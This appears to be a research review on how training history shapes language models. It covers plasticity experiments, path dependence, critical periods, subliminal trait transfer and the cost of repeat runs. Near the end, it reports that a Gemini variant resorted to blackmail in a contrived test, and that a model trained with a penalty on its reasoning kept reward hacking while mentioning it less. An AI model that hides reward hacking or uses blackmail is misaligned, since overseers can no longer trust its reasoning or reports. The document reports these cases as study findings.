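Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, asked whether a model learns faster later on if its earlier rewards depended on its own answers. The design comes from an experiment that Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published in 1967. They held pairs of dogs in harnesses and gave both dogs electric shocks. One dog could end each shock for both of them by pressing a panel with its head. The other dog, which animal researchers call "yoked", had a panel that did nothing. Both dogs therefore got the same number of shocks of the same length, but only the first had control over them.

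A day later, each dog went into a box where it could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks learned to escape just as well as dogs that had never been shocked, while most of the yoked dogs didn't learn. Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness, because they thought the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016 they reversed the explanation, arguing that passivity is the default response to shocks an animal can't control, and that the dogs with control had learned to overcome it.

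In 1964, the psychologist Russell Church objected to yoked designs because the two animals are different individuals. Each shock ends at a moment that suits the behaviour of the animal with control, so the timing fits that animal better than its yoked partner. Testing more pairs doesn't average this out, because the advantage always goes to the animal with control. Two copies of a model, by contrast, start the experiment identical. Random draws of answers and rewards will separate them, but won't systematically favour either copy.

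Schulz used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and a game with two turns in which the model answers A or B at each turn. Before the fork, Schulz trained the model to answer B and then A. The first experiment then went like this:

1. Two copies each play the game 512 times, with a weight update after every eight games.
2. The copy with control gets a reward 90% of the time when it answers B and then A, and 10% of the time otherwise. The yoked copy gets the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answers.
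3. Both copies pay a small cost whenever their first answer is B. This stands for the effort of pressing the panel.
4. Schulz clears the prompt, resets the optimiser and keeps only the weights. Both copies then learn a new version of the game with different letters. In separate runs, they learn each of the four possible pairs of answers.

Schulz measured each copy's gain as its average score during the new training minus its score just before. The copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their twins, where a point is a hundredth of a reward (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16). The difference was positive in all eight pairs, which gives a p-value of $2/2^8$, or 0.0078, the lowest possible with eight pairs in this test.

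Both groups reached the same level after 16 updates, so control affected how fast they learned but not how well they did in the end. For two of the four target answers, the copies with control started behind their twins but were ahead after four updates. In those cases, a developer who chose the model that tested better before the new training would have picked the slower learner.

All eight pairs came from one starting checkpoint, so Schulz repeated the short training before the fork eight more times. The advantage averaged 3.02 points and was positive for all eight new checkpoints. It averaged 3.90 points for four checkpoints of a model about three times as large. For each model size, all the checkpoints still came from a single pretraining run.

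### Did control help, or did its absence do harm?

To test whether the lack of control harmed the yoked copies, Schulz trained reference copies that learned nothing from rewards in the game. Every copy also practised a second game, in which it learned directly from the right answers, and the reference copies practised only that one. The yoked copies later gained 0.56 points more than the reference copies, with an interval from −0.22 to 1.50, so the lack of control did them little or no harm. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies. Among the dogs, by contrast, the yoked animals did much worse than those that had never been shocked.

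Control also changed what the copies practised. Across the eight original pairs, the copies with control answered B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while their yoked twins did so in 634. Schulz trained more copies to imitate the answers of the copies with control, but without the rewards. The imitating copies gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, nearly as much as the 3.81 points gained by the copies with control. Most of the benefit in the first experiment could therefore have come from practising a consistent answer.

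The second experiment ruled this out by fixing the answers in advance. Both copies in a pair trained on the same answers in the same order. In every eight games, two had the answer B and then A, and two got a reward. One copy always got its rewards in the B-then-A games, while the other got them in two games picked at random. Both then trained on a new task, which required three answers in a row with three options for each. In all 16 pairs, the copy rewarded in the B-then-A games learned this task faster than its twin. Its average advantage was 8.67 points of probability (95% interval 7.71 to 9.45).

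"Control" may be misleading, since neither copy chose its answers. One copy's updates kept pushing it towards the same answer, while its twin's pushed it towards whatever answers happened to get the rewards. Schulz leaves open whether the rewards have to follow the answers, or whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would have the same effect. The second experiment also had no reference copies, so harm to the twin could explain part of the difference. The twin had already learned to answer B and then A, and three-quarters of its random rewards, on average, went to other answers. All 16 pairs came from the same starting checkpoint, and the second experiment was not repeated from others.

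Schulz could predict the results of the first experiment from the weights before the new training began. If training changes a model's weights by a small amount $\delta$, its outputs change approximately linearly:

$$f(\theta + \delta) \approx f(\theta) + J\delta$$

The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix that holds the effect of each weight on each output. Schulz used each copy's starting answers and Jacobian to simulate the new training. The predicted advantages for the four target answers ranged from 3.08 to 5.39 points, and the actual ones from 3.27 to 5.39. The predicted advantage almost vanished when Schulz gave both copies the same Jacobian, and it reversed when their Jacobians were swapped. The copies therefore differed in how training steps changed their answers, which a test of the answers themselves can't measure.

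This result comes from small models and a toy task. Training changed only 37.7 million weights in the smaller model, and nobody knows whether the effect occurs in a large assistant. Schulz suggests testing this in real post-training by randomly reassigning the rewards for a growing share of prompts and checking whether the model then learns later tasks more slowly. If it does, an unreliable grader would slow later learning, an effect that developers don't currently measure.

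### Path dependence

An early difference between twins may last or may disappear as training continues. Researchers call a training process path-dependent if details that seem irrelevant, such as the seed or the order of the data, change the final model's behaviour. It is path-independent if it reaches roughly the same result anyway. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the term this way for fine-tuning. The two extremes predict different results:

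| Experiment | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs with new seeds | The models behave differently on unfamiliar cases, perhaps in separate clusters | The models behave alike |
| Forked runs with different data for a short time, then the same data | The copies stay different | The copies become alike again |
| Tests halfway through training | The results predict the final model's behaviour | Later training can change the results completely |

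Real training falls somewhere in between, and where it falls can vary by trait. The 100 fine-tuned BERTs all failed on passive sentences but varied widely on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

The first two rows of the table can also conflict. A recipe might give nearly the same model with every seed, but a deliberate change to the early data might still have a permanent effect. A researcher who did only repeat runs would then wrongly conclude that early training doesn't matter. High path dependence would partly help developers, because they could detect and correct a bad trait early, but it would also mean that two companies with almost the same recipe could get models that behave differently.

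### When a run becomes committed

Forked runs can show at what point chance stops deciding where a run ends up. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, developed the following test:

1. Train a network for $k$ steps and save a checkpoint.
2. Make two copies and finish training each with a different data order (and different random alterations of the images, where the recipe uses them).
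3. Blend the two finished networks by averaging their weights in different proportions, such as 90% of one and 10% of the other, and measure each blend's error.
4. Repeat with forks at other steps.

If all the blends work about as well as the two finished networks, the networks are linearly mode connected. It helps to think of the loss as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. Two connected networks are in the same basin, and a straight line between them doesn't cross a ridge. For finished weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and error $\mathcal{E}$, the height of the ridge is

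$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \mathcal{E}\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2\big) - \frac{\mathcal{E}(W_1) + \mathcal{E}(W_2)}{2}$$

Frankle and colleagues tested image classifiers and counted two copies as being in the same basin if the ridge between them was less than two percentage points. When they forked the copies before the first training step, blends of the finished copies did no better than guessing for all but the smallest network, even though each copy worked well on its own. But copies of ResNet-20, a small classifier, ended in the same basin if they were forked after 2,000 of the 63,000 steps (3% of training). For ResNet-50, a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, the fork had to come about 20% of the way through training. After that point, the data order no longer affected which basin the network reached.

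Copies that fork late have less time to drift apart, which could also explain the pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of two networks for a full-length run after the fork, with the learning rate reset to its starting value, and the results hardly changed.

Two networks in the same basin can still disagree about individual images, because the test measures only the error of the blends. The test also works much better for forked runs, whose neurons usually stay in the same order, than for repeat runs with new starting weights, where averaging can mix unrelated neurons.

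### Two basins for the 100 BERTs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that the 100 fine-tuned BERTs did not all share a basin, even though they started from the same pretrained weights. Similar image classifiers had shared one. Blends of two models that both did well on the swapped sentences worked on ordinary sentence pairs, and so did blends of two models that both did badly. Blends of a good and a bad model had a higher loss.

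Juneja and colleagues measured the ridge between every pair of models and used a standard clustering method to sort the models into two groups. The smaller group contained mostly models that treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Models in the larger group used sentence structure but were more likely to rely on a different shortcut, based on whole phrases that the two sentences share. The sorting used only ordinary sentence pairs, on which all 100 models scored nearly the same.

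Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, call the division by basin essentially equivalent to the division by test score. This is a little too strong, since Juneja and colleagues found that models near the boundary behaved somewhat like those on the other side. To find where the groups differ, Brown and colleagues took the ten best and ten worst models and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Joins in the first three-quarters of the network barely reduced accuracy. Later joins reduced it a lot, but only if the two models came from different groups. The BERTs apparently built up similar information and then used it differently in their last few layers.

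Juneja and colleagues also followed models through fine-tuning on another task, recognising duplicate questions. Some models near the boundary moved into the larger group, but models well inside either group moved further in. More training would probably not have helped those in the wrong basin, but a developer could have spotted them early and restarted with another seed.

Longer pretraining may prevent the split. RoBERTa was trained for longer and on more data than BERT, and the RoBERTa models that Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned did not fall into separate basins. The Alignment Forum essay also cites a comparison in which later RoBERTa checkpoints were more likely to produce connected models, but each experiment used only one pair of models. The essay speculates that the large language models of its time had seen too little data for their size, so fine-tuning them would be path-dependent,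 as with BERT. Ginjala and colleagues' speech models varied with the fine-tuning seed, which fits this prediction but doesn't show that they were in separate basins.

### Networks that first see blurred images

Some animals need certain experiences early in life, during what are called critical periods. Kittens that can't see through one eye in their first months may never see normally with it, even after the eye opens. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for critical periods in image classifiers. They blurred all the CIFAR-10 training images for a number of epochs (passes through the data), then trained on sharp images for 160 more, so every network saw the same number of sharp images.

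If the blur lasted more than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high as normal. Achille and colleagues also blurred the images for 40 epochs starting at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none when it began late.

The type of disturbance mattered as much as its timing. Networks recovered quickly when they were first trained on upside-down images or scrambled labels. Even replacing the images with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. Blurring does more harm because the network learns that images have no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing about images from noise.

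Achille and colleagues explain the critical period by the strength of a network's internal connections. They measured this with the Fisher information, which indicates how much a network's outputs change when its weights change slightly. The Fisher information rose rapidly early in training and then fell, and the harm from a temporary blur closely followed the same curve. They suggest that a network can redistribute its connections only in the early phase, though their evidence is mostly that the two curves match.

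Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect. In these experiments, the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch. A network that had spent 100 epochs on blurred images started on the sharp ones with only about 5% of the original rate ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$), so each step changed its weights much less. When Pawlak reset the rate to its starting value, most of the effect disappeared. Achille and colleagues had also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, so the falling rate can't be the whole explanation. Pawlak suggests that a low or constant rate may be too weak to undo what the network has already learned.

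Early damage can also be hard to notice. When Pawlak blurred the images in only some classes at the start of training, the finished networks often misclassified other images as belonging to those classes, even when overall accuracy stayed high.

Critical periods don't appear in every kind of training. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained speech models on two languages and varied when the second began and when the first stopped. They tested how well the models distinguished speech sounds. Models that started the second language later tended to do better in it, the opposite of a critical period effect.

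### When in pretraining does a kind of data matter most?

Some data work best at the very start of pretraining. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small language models on lists of operations that add an item to a stack or remove the top one. The models had to work out which items were left. For example, after "add A, add B, remove, add C", the answer is A and C. This stage used about 1% as many tokens as the web text that followed.

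After fine-tuning, the models trained on stacks scored up to 3.9 points higher out of 100 on questions that need several facts in sequence, but they were no better at predicting text. Mixing the stack data into the web text helped far less, and training on it after the web text didn't help. The late version may be at a disadvantage, however, because training only on stack operations just before fine-tuning could make the model forget some language.

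Shinnick and colleagues used three pretraining seeds, each with three fine-tuning seeds, so a gain of 3.9 points is significant if the standard deviation between pretraining runs is below about 1.7 points. The content of the early data mattered too. Models trained to remove the oldest item instead of the newest predicted text equally well but did worse on the questions than models with no such training.

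*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* reports that models could benefit from a high share of computer code in their training data if the code was introduced early, but needed a lower share if it was introduced late. Adding more code late therefore couldn't make up for the delay. In one comparison, small models trained on 128 billion tokens. Some got 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards, and others got 100% code from 83 billion onwards. The first group did better on code after fine-tuning, even though it had seen only about 23 billion tokens of code, compared with 45 billion for the second group. But this comparison changed the mixture as well as the timing, and the five seeds behind each result seem to repeat only the fine-tuning.

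Pawlak's result suggests another explanation for such findings. Language-model developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so late data change the weights less. In the code experiment, the learning rate followed a cosine curve. If the curve ended at zero, the rate would have fallen to about 28% of its peak by 83 billion tokens. To separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of how long the model has already trained, researchers could fork runs at several checkpoints and train every copy on the same code at the same learning rate.

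*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on the same data in different orders, using a five-state description of training like the one van der Wal and colleagues used. The models went through the same states, but the order of the data affected how long they spent in each.

The effect of a single example may reverse during training. Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, showed this in a toy model that learned broad categories before narrow ones, and found similar changes in language models. For instance, an example about robins may at first improve a network's predictions about penguins, because both are birds, but make them worse later, when the network has to tell the two apart. A data ablation that removes the example from all of training would measure only its net effect.

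*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* estimates that literary text contributes most in early pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove later than behaviour learned in post-training. But in the experiments with stories about AIs, stories introduced late in training had most of the effect of stories included throughout.

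### Traits that pass between models through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which seemed to depend on the starting weights. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often. The preference transferred when teacher and student were copies of the same model, but the researchers found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights.

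A simplified version of their explanation uses the Jacobian again. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's have since moved by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the inner product with $\Delta$:

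$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step never points away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. If the two models started from different weights, $\Delta$ is too large for the approximation, and the step may point away from the teacher. The argument covers only one step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) trained small digit classifiers with 100 seeds and reports that the alignment persists over many steps and contributes to the transfer.

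The effect can be fragile in larger models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A seven-billion-parameter student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about its favourite animal, up from 9%, when the conversation began with the same instructions as in its fine-tuning. Without those instructions, it did so in only 13%. The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights.

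Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of a small Pythia model. They also tested directly whether teacher and student need the same starting weights, using numbers the teacher wrote. The table shows the share of students that chose the teacher's animal more often than every control student did. The rise is the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

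| What teacher and student share | Pythia: share of students | Pythia: rise in points | OLMo: share of students | OLMo: rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same trained model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order (Pythia) or training text (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, and even between Pythia and OLMo models, so it does not require the same starting weights. Sharing them made transfer stronger in Pythia but not in OLMo. In both families, transfer was by far the strongest between copies of the same trained model. Two models that start with the same weights but train on different data seem to lose much of what makes this kind of transfer easy.

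The thousands of students in the table come from only a few pretrained models. Tang and colleagues had to retrain two models themselves for the Pythia row that shares only the data order, because they found that the PolyPythias models released as differing only in their starting weights actually had the same ones. If *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* used those models, its tentative conclusion that data order adds more variation than starting weights may just reflect this mistake. Tang and colleagues still treat the main PolyPythias runs as differing in both starting weights and data order.

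How often each number appears can be enough to transmit part of the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies as the first numbers in its answers. These produced 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, probably mattered more in OLMo.

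A shared start mattered less with another training method, in which the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher's probabilities for each next token guided its updates. Preferences then passed between different models about as well as between copies. But those probabilities include ones for animal names, even when no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues left the names out of a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply, and transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished.

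The ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up also develop at different times. With this second method, a Pythia teacher from step 2,000 could influence students from later checkpoints, but later teachers had almost no effect on a student from step 2,000. With number sequences, transfer between copies of the same checkpoint stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply. How easily a model picks up a trait therefore depends on its stage of training as well as its starting weights. Developers commonly train a student from a copy of its teacher because this often works better, but unwanted traits passed through the number sequences most easily in this arrangement.

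## What repeat runs cost and what frontier developers do instead

All the repeated pretraining described so far used models much smaller than the ones behind today's assistants. The largest model that researchers trained ten times had seven billion parameters. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes roughly 10,000 times as much computing to train. The companies that build them run many experiments, but as far as outsiders can tell, most of these use small models or repeat only the last part of training.

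### How much computing a run takes

The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. To predict one token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the gradient takes about four more. The estimate ignores part of the work of attention, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, $N$ counts only those.

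Training each 410-million-parameter PolyPythias model on 300 billion tokens took about $7 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Madaan and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens, which took about $9 \times 10^{21}$ operations per model.

Companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train frontier models. But in December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations each, and that many took far fewer. His post is covered in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since McCandlish wrote only "most".

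So $10^{26}$ FLOP is a reasonable round number for a frontier run, though a particular model could be well above or below it. That is enough compute for about 11,000 of Madaan and colleagues' runs, or 135,000 of the PolyPythias runs.

### The price of ten runs

A modest experiment might do five training runs under each of two conditions, such as with and without a certain kind of text. That is enough to detect a difference of about two standard deviations, according to the formula for sample size.

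To price a training run, we need to know how much work a chip does in an hour and what that hour costs. Each of Tice and colleagues' models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations and 20,000 H100-hours. Each chip therefore did about $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ useful operations per hour, roughly a third of its theoretical maximum. The hobby project described in *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* used about 90 H100-hours for $200, or $2.20 an hour.

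| Model and data | H100-hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, 300 billion tokens | 650 | $1,400 | $14,000 |
| 7 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | 7,700 | $17,000 | $170,000 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 20,000 | $44,000 | $440,000 |
| Frontier run of $10^{26}$ operations | 88 million | $190 million | $1.9 billion |

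These figures are rough because very small models use less of a chip's capacity, newer chips do more work per dollar, and the table leaves out staff, testing and failed runs. But the last row is at least the right order of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimated that the final training run of GPT-4.5, a large model OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million.

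Confirming small effects costs much more. The 88 runs that might settle whether stories about bad AIs make models worse would cost about $3.9 million for models the size of Tice and colleagues' and $17 billion for frontier models.

The largest companies could afford ten frontier runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Ten runs would take about 4% of the 2026 amount.

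### Why companies don't train the same large model twice

A company with 100,000 H100s would need about 37 days for one run of $10^{26}$ operations and about a year for ten, and it could not use those chips for anything else during that time. Epoch AI says that developers short of computing find it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users, and a repeat run takes chips away from all three.

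The most direct alternative to repeating a run is to train a better model. The number of operations is proportional to $N \times D$, so the computing for two runs can train one model with about 1.4 times as many parameters on 1.4 times as much text. The computing for ten runs can train one that is 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. A repeat run gives the company a second model about as good as the first, and Jordan's results with image classifiers suggest that picking the better of the two wouldn't help much.

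Companies limit the computing they use even for the training run they need. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, partly because a larger run would have taken longer and OpenAI was under strong pressure from competitors.

A company might still want to know whether a bad trait in its new model came from the recipe or the seed, since that would tell it whether to change the recipe or just train again. But a single repeat would hardly answer the question. If one of the two runs has the trait, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. The company would need at least five or ten runs to learn much, and by the time it had them, it would probably have moved on to a different recipe.

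### Where the experiments happen

OpenAI already uses most of its research computing for work other than the final training of released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with $9 billion projected for 2025. If the final training run of GPT-4.5 cost $400 million, it would be 8% of the 2024 figure.

To estimate the split, Epoch AI added up the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI published or released between April 2024 and March 2025, leaving out the trial runs that prepared for them, which developers call derisking runs. The remainder includes any models that OpenAI trained but never released, so the estimate doesn't isolate spending on experiments, let alone on repeat runs.

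Epoch AI found that final training runs were also a small share of research spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI suggests that frontier companies have to spend heavily on experiments because they face many plausible research directions and don't know which will work. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, so their share of computation is probably smaller than their share of spending.

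Much more is public about SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, because its developers described the whole project in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook, ablations and debugging took more than 160,000 GPU-hours, over half as many as the final run on 11 trillion tokens.

The playbook uses "ablation" for any trial change to the recipe, including changes to the network's design. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) says most of these trials trained a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens. Each of these therefore took about $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly 1/700 of the number in the final run. In one trial, a form of attention that needs less memory worked as well as the standard form, so the team used it in the full-size model.

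### Small runs as a guide to large ones

SmolLM3's ablations were proxy runs, which are small, cheap runs used to predict the results of a large one. They rest on the assumption that the better option for the small model is also better for the large one. *DataDecide* (2025) tests this for the choice of training data. Its researchers pretrained models of 14 sizes, from four million to one billion parameters, on 25 collections of text, using up to 100 billion tokens per model. They then checked how well the small models' scores on ten tests predicted which collections were best for the largest model.

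Ranking the 25 collections using models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of the 300 possible pairs in the same order as using models with one billion. Guessing would get half of them right. A run at the smaller size takes about 2% as much computing if the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. Most of the mistakes are probably between collections of nearly equal quality, where the wrong choice does little harm.

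The researchers needed much less computing to predict results on MMLU and ARC than on HellaSwag. Results on some tests, such as SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, were hard to predict at every size.

Developers can also run several small sizes and extrapolate. Loss usually falls with computing along a curve such as

$$L(C) = E + A\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used. $A$ is the rest of the loss at a starting amount $C_0$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly that part shrinks.

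In an invented example, two data sets both have $\alpha = 0.1$. The first has $E = 2.0$ and $A = 1.0$, and the second has $E = 1.9$ and $A = 1.2$. At $C_0$ the first is better, with a loss of 3.0 against 3.1. Its lead shrinks to 0.06 with ten times the compute and to 0.03 with a hundred times, and the second becomes better at about a thousand times. A developer who trained only at $C_0$ would choose the wrong data set for a run larger than that. Runs at three sizes would reveal the shrinking lead, as long as the variation between seeds was well below 0.03.

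The extra effort of extrapolating seems to help little with real data sets. *DataDecide* tested eight extrapolation methods, and none made better decisions for the same amount of computing than ranking the data sets at one model size. Fitting a curve to a few noisy runs introduces errors, which can outweigh the benefit if the curves seldom cross.

A forecast of loss also covers only part of what people want to know about a model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. A proxy model may also be too weak for the relevant test. For example, researchers can't find out whether a model would cheat on a task with several steps if it can't carry out such a task.

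The main advantage of proxy runs is that researchers can afford to repeat them. For the price of one frontier run, a team could train 135,000 models the size of the largest PolyPythias, far more than it would need to measure even a rare trait at that size.

### Stopping early

A developer can shorten the training instead of shrinking the model. Soldaini and colleagues (2024) built Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens. They compared versions of their data by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. Training on 150 billion tokens takes about a twentieth of the computing needed to train the same model on the whole collection.

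Short runs work well for finding which data help a model early in training and for catching mistakes that ruin a run from the start. They can be misleading about data that a longer run would have to repeat. Suppose one collection has 150 billion excellent tokens and another has three trillion ordinary ones. In a run of 150 billion tokens, the model trains on the excellent collection once and probably does better with it. In a run of three trillion, it would have to train on the same text 20 times, and it might do better with the larger collection.

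The falling learning rate makes it harder to compare a shortened run with a full one, because much of the late drop in loss comes from the low rate at the end. A model stopped partway hasn't had that phase, so it looks worse than it should. The developer can fit the whole schedule into the shorter run, but that run may then differ from the first part of a long one.

Some problems also appear only late. A comparison of PolyPythias that stopped at step 10,000 would have missed the later drop in accuracy entirely.

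### Repeating only the end

Forking is the only one of these methods that lets a developer experiment on the full-size model. If a share $s$ of the computing comes before the fork, training $k$ copies to the end takes

$$s + k(1 - s)$$

times as much computing as one run. Ten copies that fork 90% of the way through take 1.9 times as much, compared with ten times for separate runs. A developer who already has the checkpoint needs only the second term, so ten copies of the last tenth cost the same as one full run. Ten copies of the last hundredth would cost about $19 million at the frontier. OpenAI's midtraining test used this approach, and Zhao and colleagues' replacement of a finished model's last layers is a related way to avoid repeating pretraining.

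Google DeepMind has used repeated fine-tuning to trace odd behaviour in Gemini. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Gemini fine-tuned on example answers but not trained with reinforcement learning. Unlike other models, it expressed negative emotions, was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The obvious remedy, removing examples of the unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data, often works poorly.

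Engels and Nanda compared the post-training of Gemini with that of Olmo, an open model. They traced the date confusion and the blackmail mostly to the teacher, the model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but dropping the prompts did not. A team that only dropped the prompts would have concluded that they were unrelated to the problem. The negative emotion depended less on the teacher, though Engels and Nanda think this may be because their prompts leave that behaviour underspecified.

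Developers can use late forks to learn which data or rewards change a large model's conduct and how much the results of the last training stage vary between runs, but not how chance in pretraining affects the model. They could also repeat the full training of a small model, but this would miss any variation that arises only when a large model is pretrained from scratch.

### Comparing one release with the next

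Comparing models that a company has already released costs almost nothing, and over many releases it can reveal clear trends. In December 2026, Anthropic published the pretraining loss of its models since the first Claude in 2023, and Kaplan describes a similar series from OpenAI that goes back to GPT-3.5. Loss falls over time in both series, and a decline lasting several years at two companies is very unlikely to be luck.

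The method is much weaker for explaining why a particular behavior changed. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, for example, OpenAI changed the amount of computing in the final training run and put more emphasis on post-training. If GPT-5 flatters users less, the cause could be the computing, the post-training, the new data or the seed.

A company may also retrain or drop a model that turns out badly, so the models it releases could vary less than the training runs behind them.

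Successive releases also may not be independent. If an earlier model writes the example answers for the next one, it can pass on its quirks, as the teacher did in Engels and Nanda's experiments. A habit that appears in three releases in a row then looks like a product of the shared recipe, when it may have started by accident in the first model and passed to the other two through the examples.

### A comparison that arose by accident

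Training mistakes sometimes produce unplanned comparisons. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. During that run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

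The penalty on the model's reasoning, rather than longer training, probably caused the decline in openness. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a comparable second run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In that run, the reasoning was hidden from the part of training that had penalised it, and the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. The model hadn't stopped hacking in the first run, since signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common.

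The second run supports the claim about how often the model mentioned hacking. The only figures quoted for the rise in silent hacks come from the start and end of the first run. Each condition had only one run, and Google describes the run with the penalty as small and not part of any production model. The case is a useful warning about penalising a model's reasoning, but it can't replace a full-size experiment.

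### Do findings from small models hold for large ones?

The evidence that results from small models carry over to larger ones is strongest for loss and average test scores. *DataDecide*'s rankings mostly held from 150 million to one billion parameters, and the PolyPythias learned simple features of language at nearly the same training steps at every size. Developers' spending is indirect evidence too, because companies would have little reason to spend billions of dollars on experiments whose results didn't carry over at all.

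These tests cover a small part of the distance to the frontier, though. *DataDecide*'s step from 150 million to one billion parameters multiplies the computing by about 44. Going from its largest runs to a run of $10^{26}$ operations multiplies it by about 170,000, or roughly three more steps of that size. If each of those steps reversed a fifth of the pairs at random, a ranking at one billion parameters would order only 61% of pairs correctly at the frontier. The real figure is probably higher, because close pairs are the most likely to reverse, but a developer would still have reason to check its choices at several intermediate sizes.

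Some methods also help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters on each token. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations and four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A developer who tried it only on small models might see too little benefit to adopt it. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so they would have regular chances to notice such effects as their models grow.

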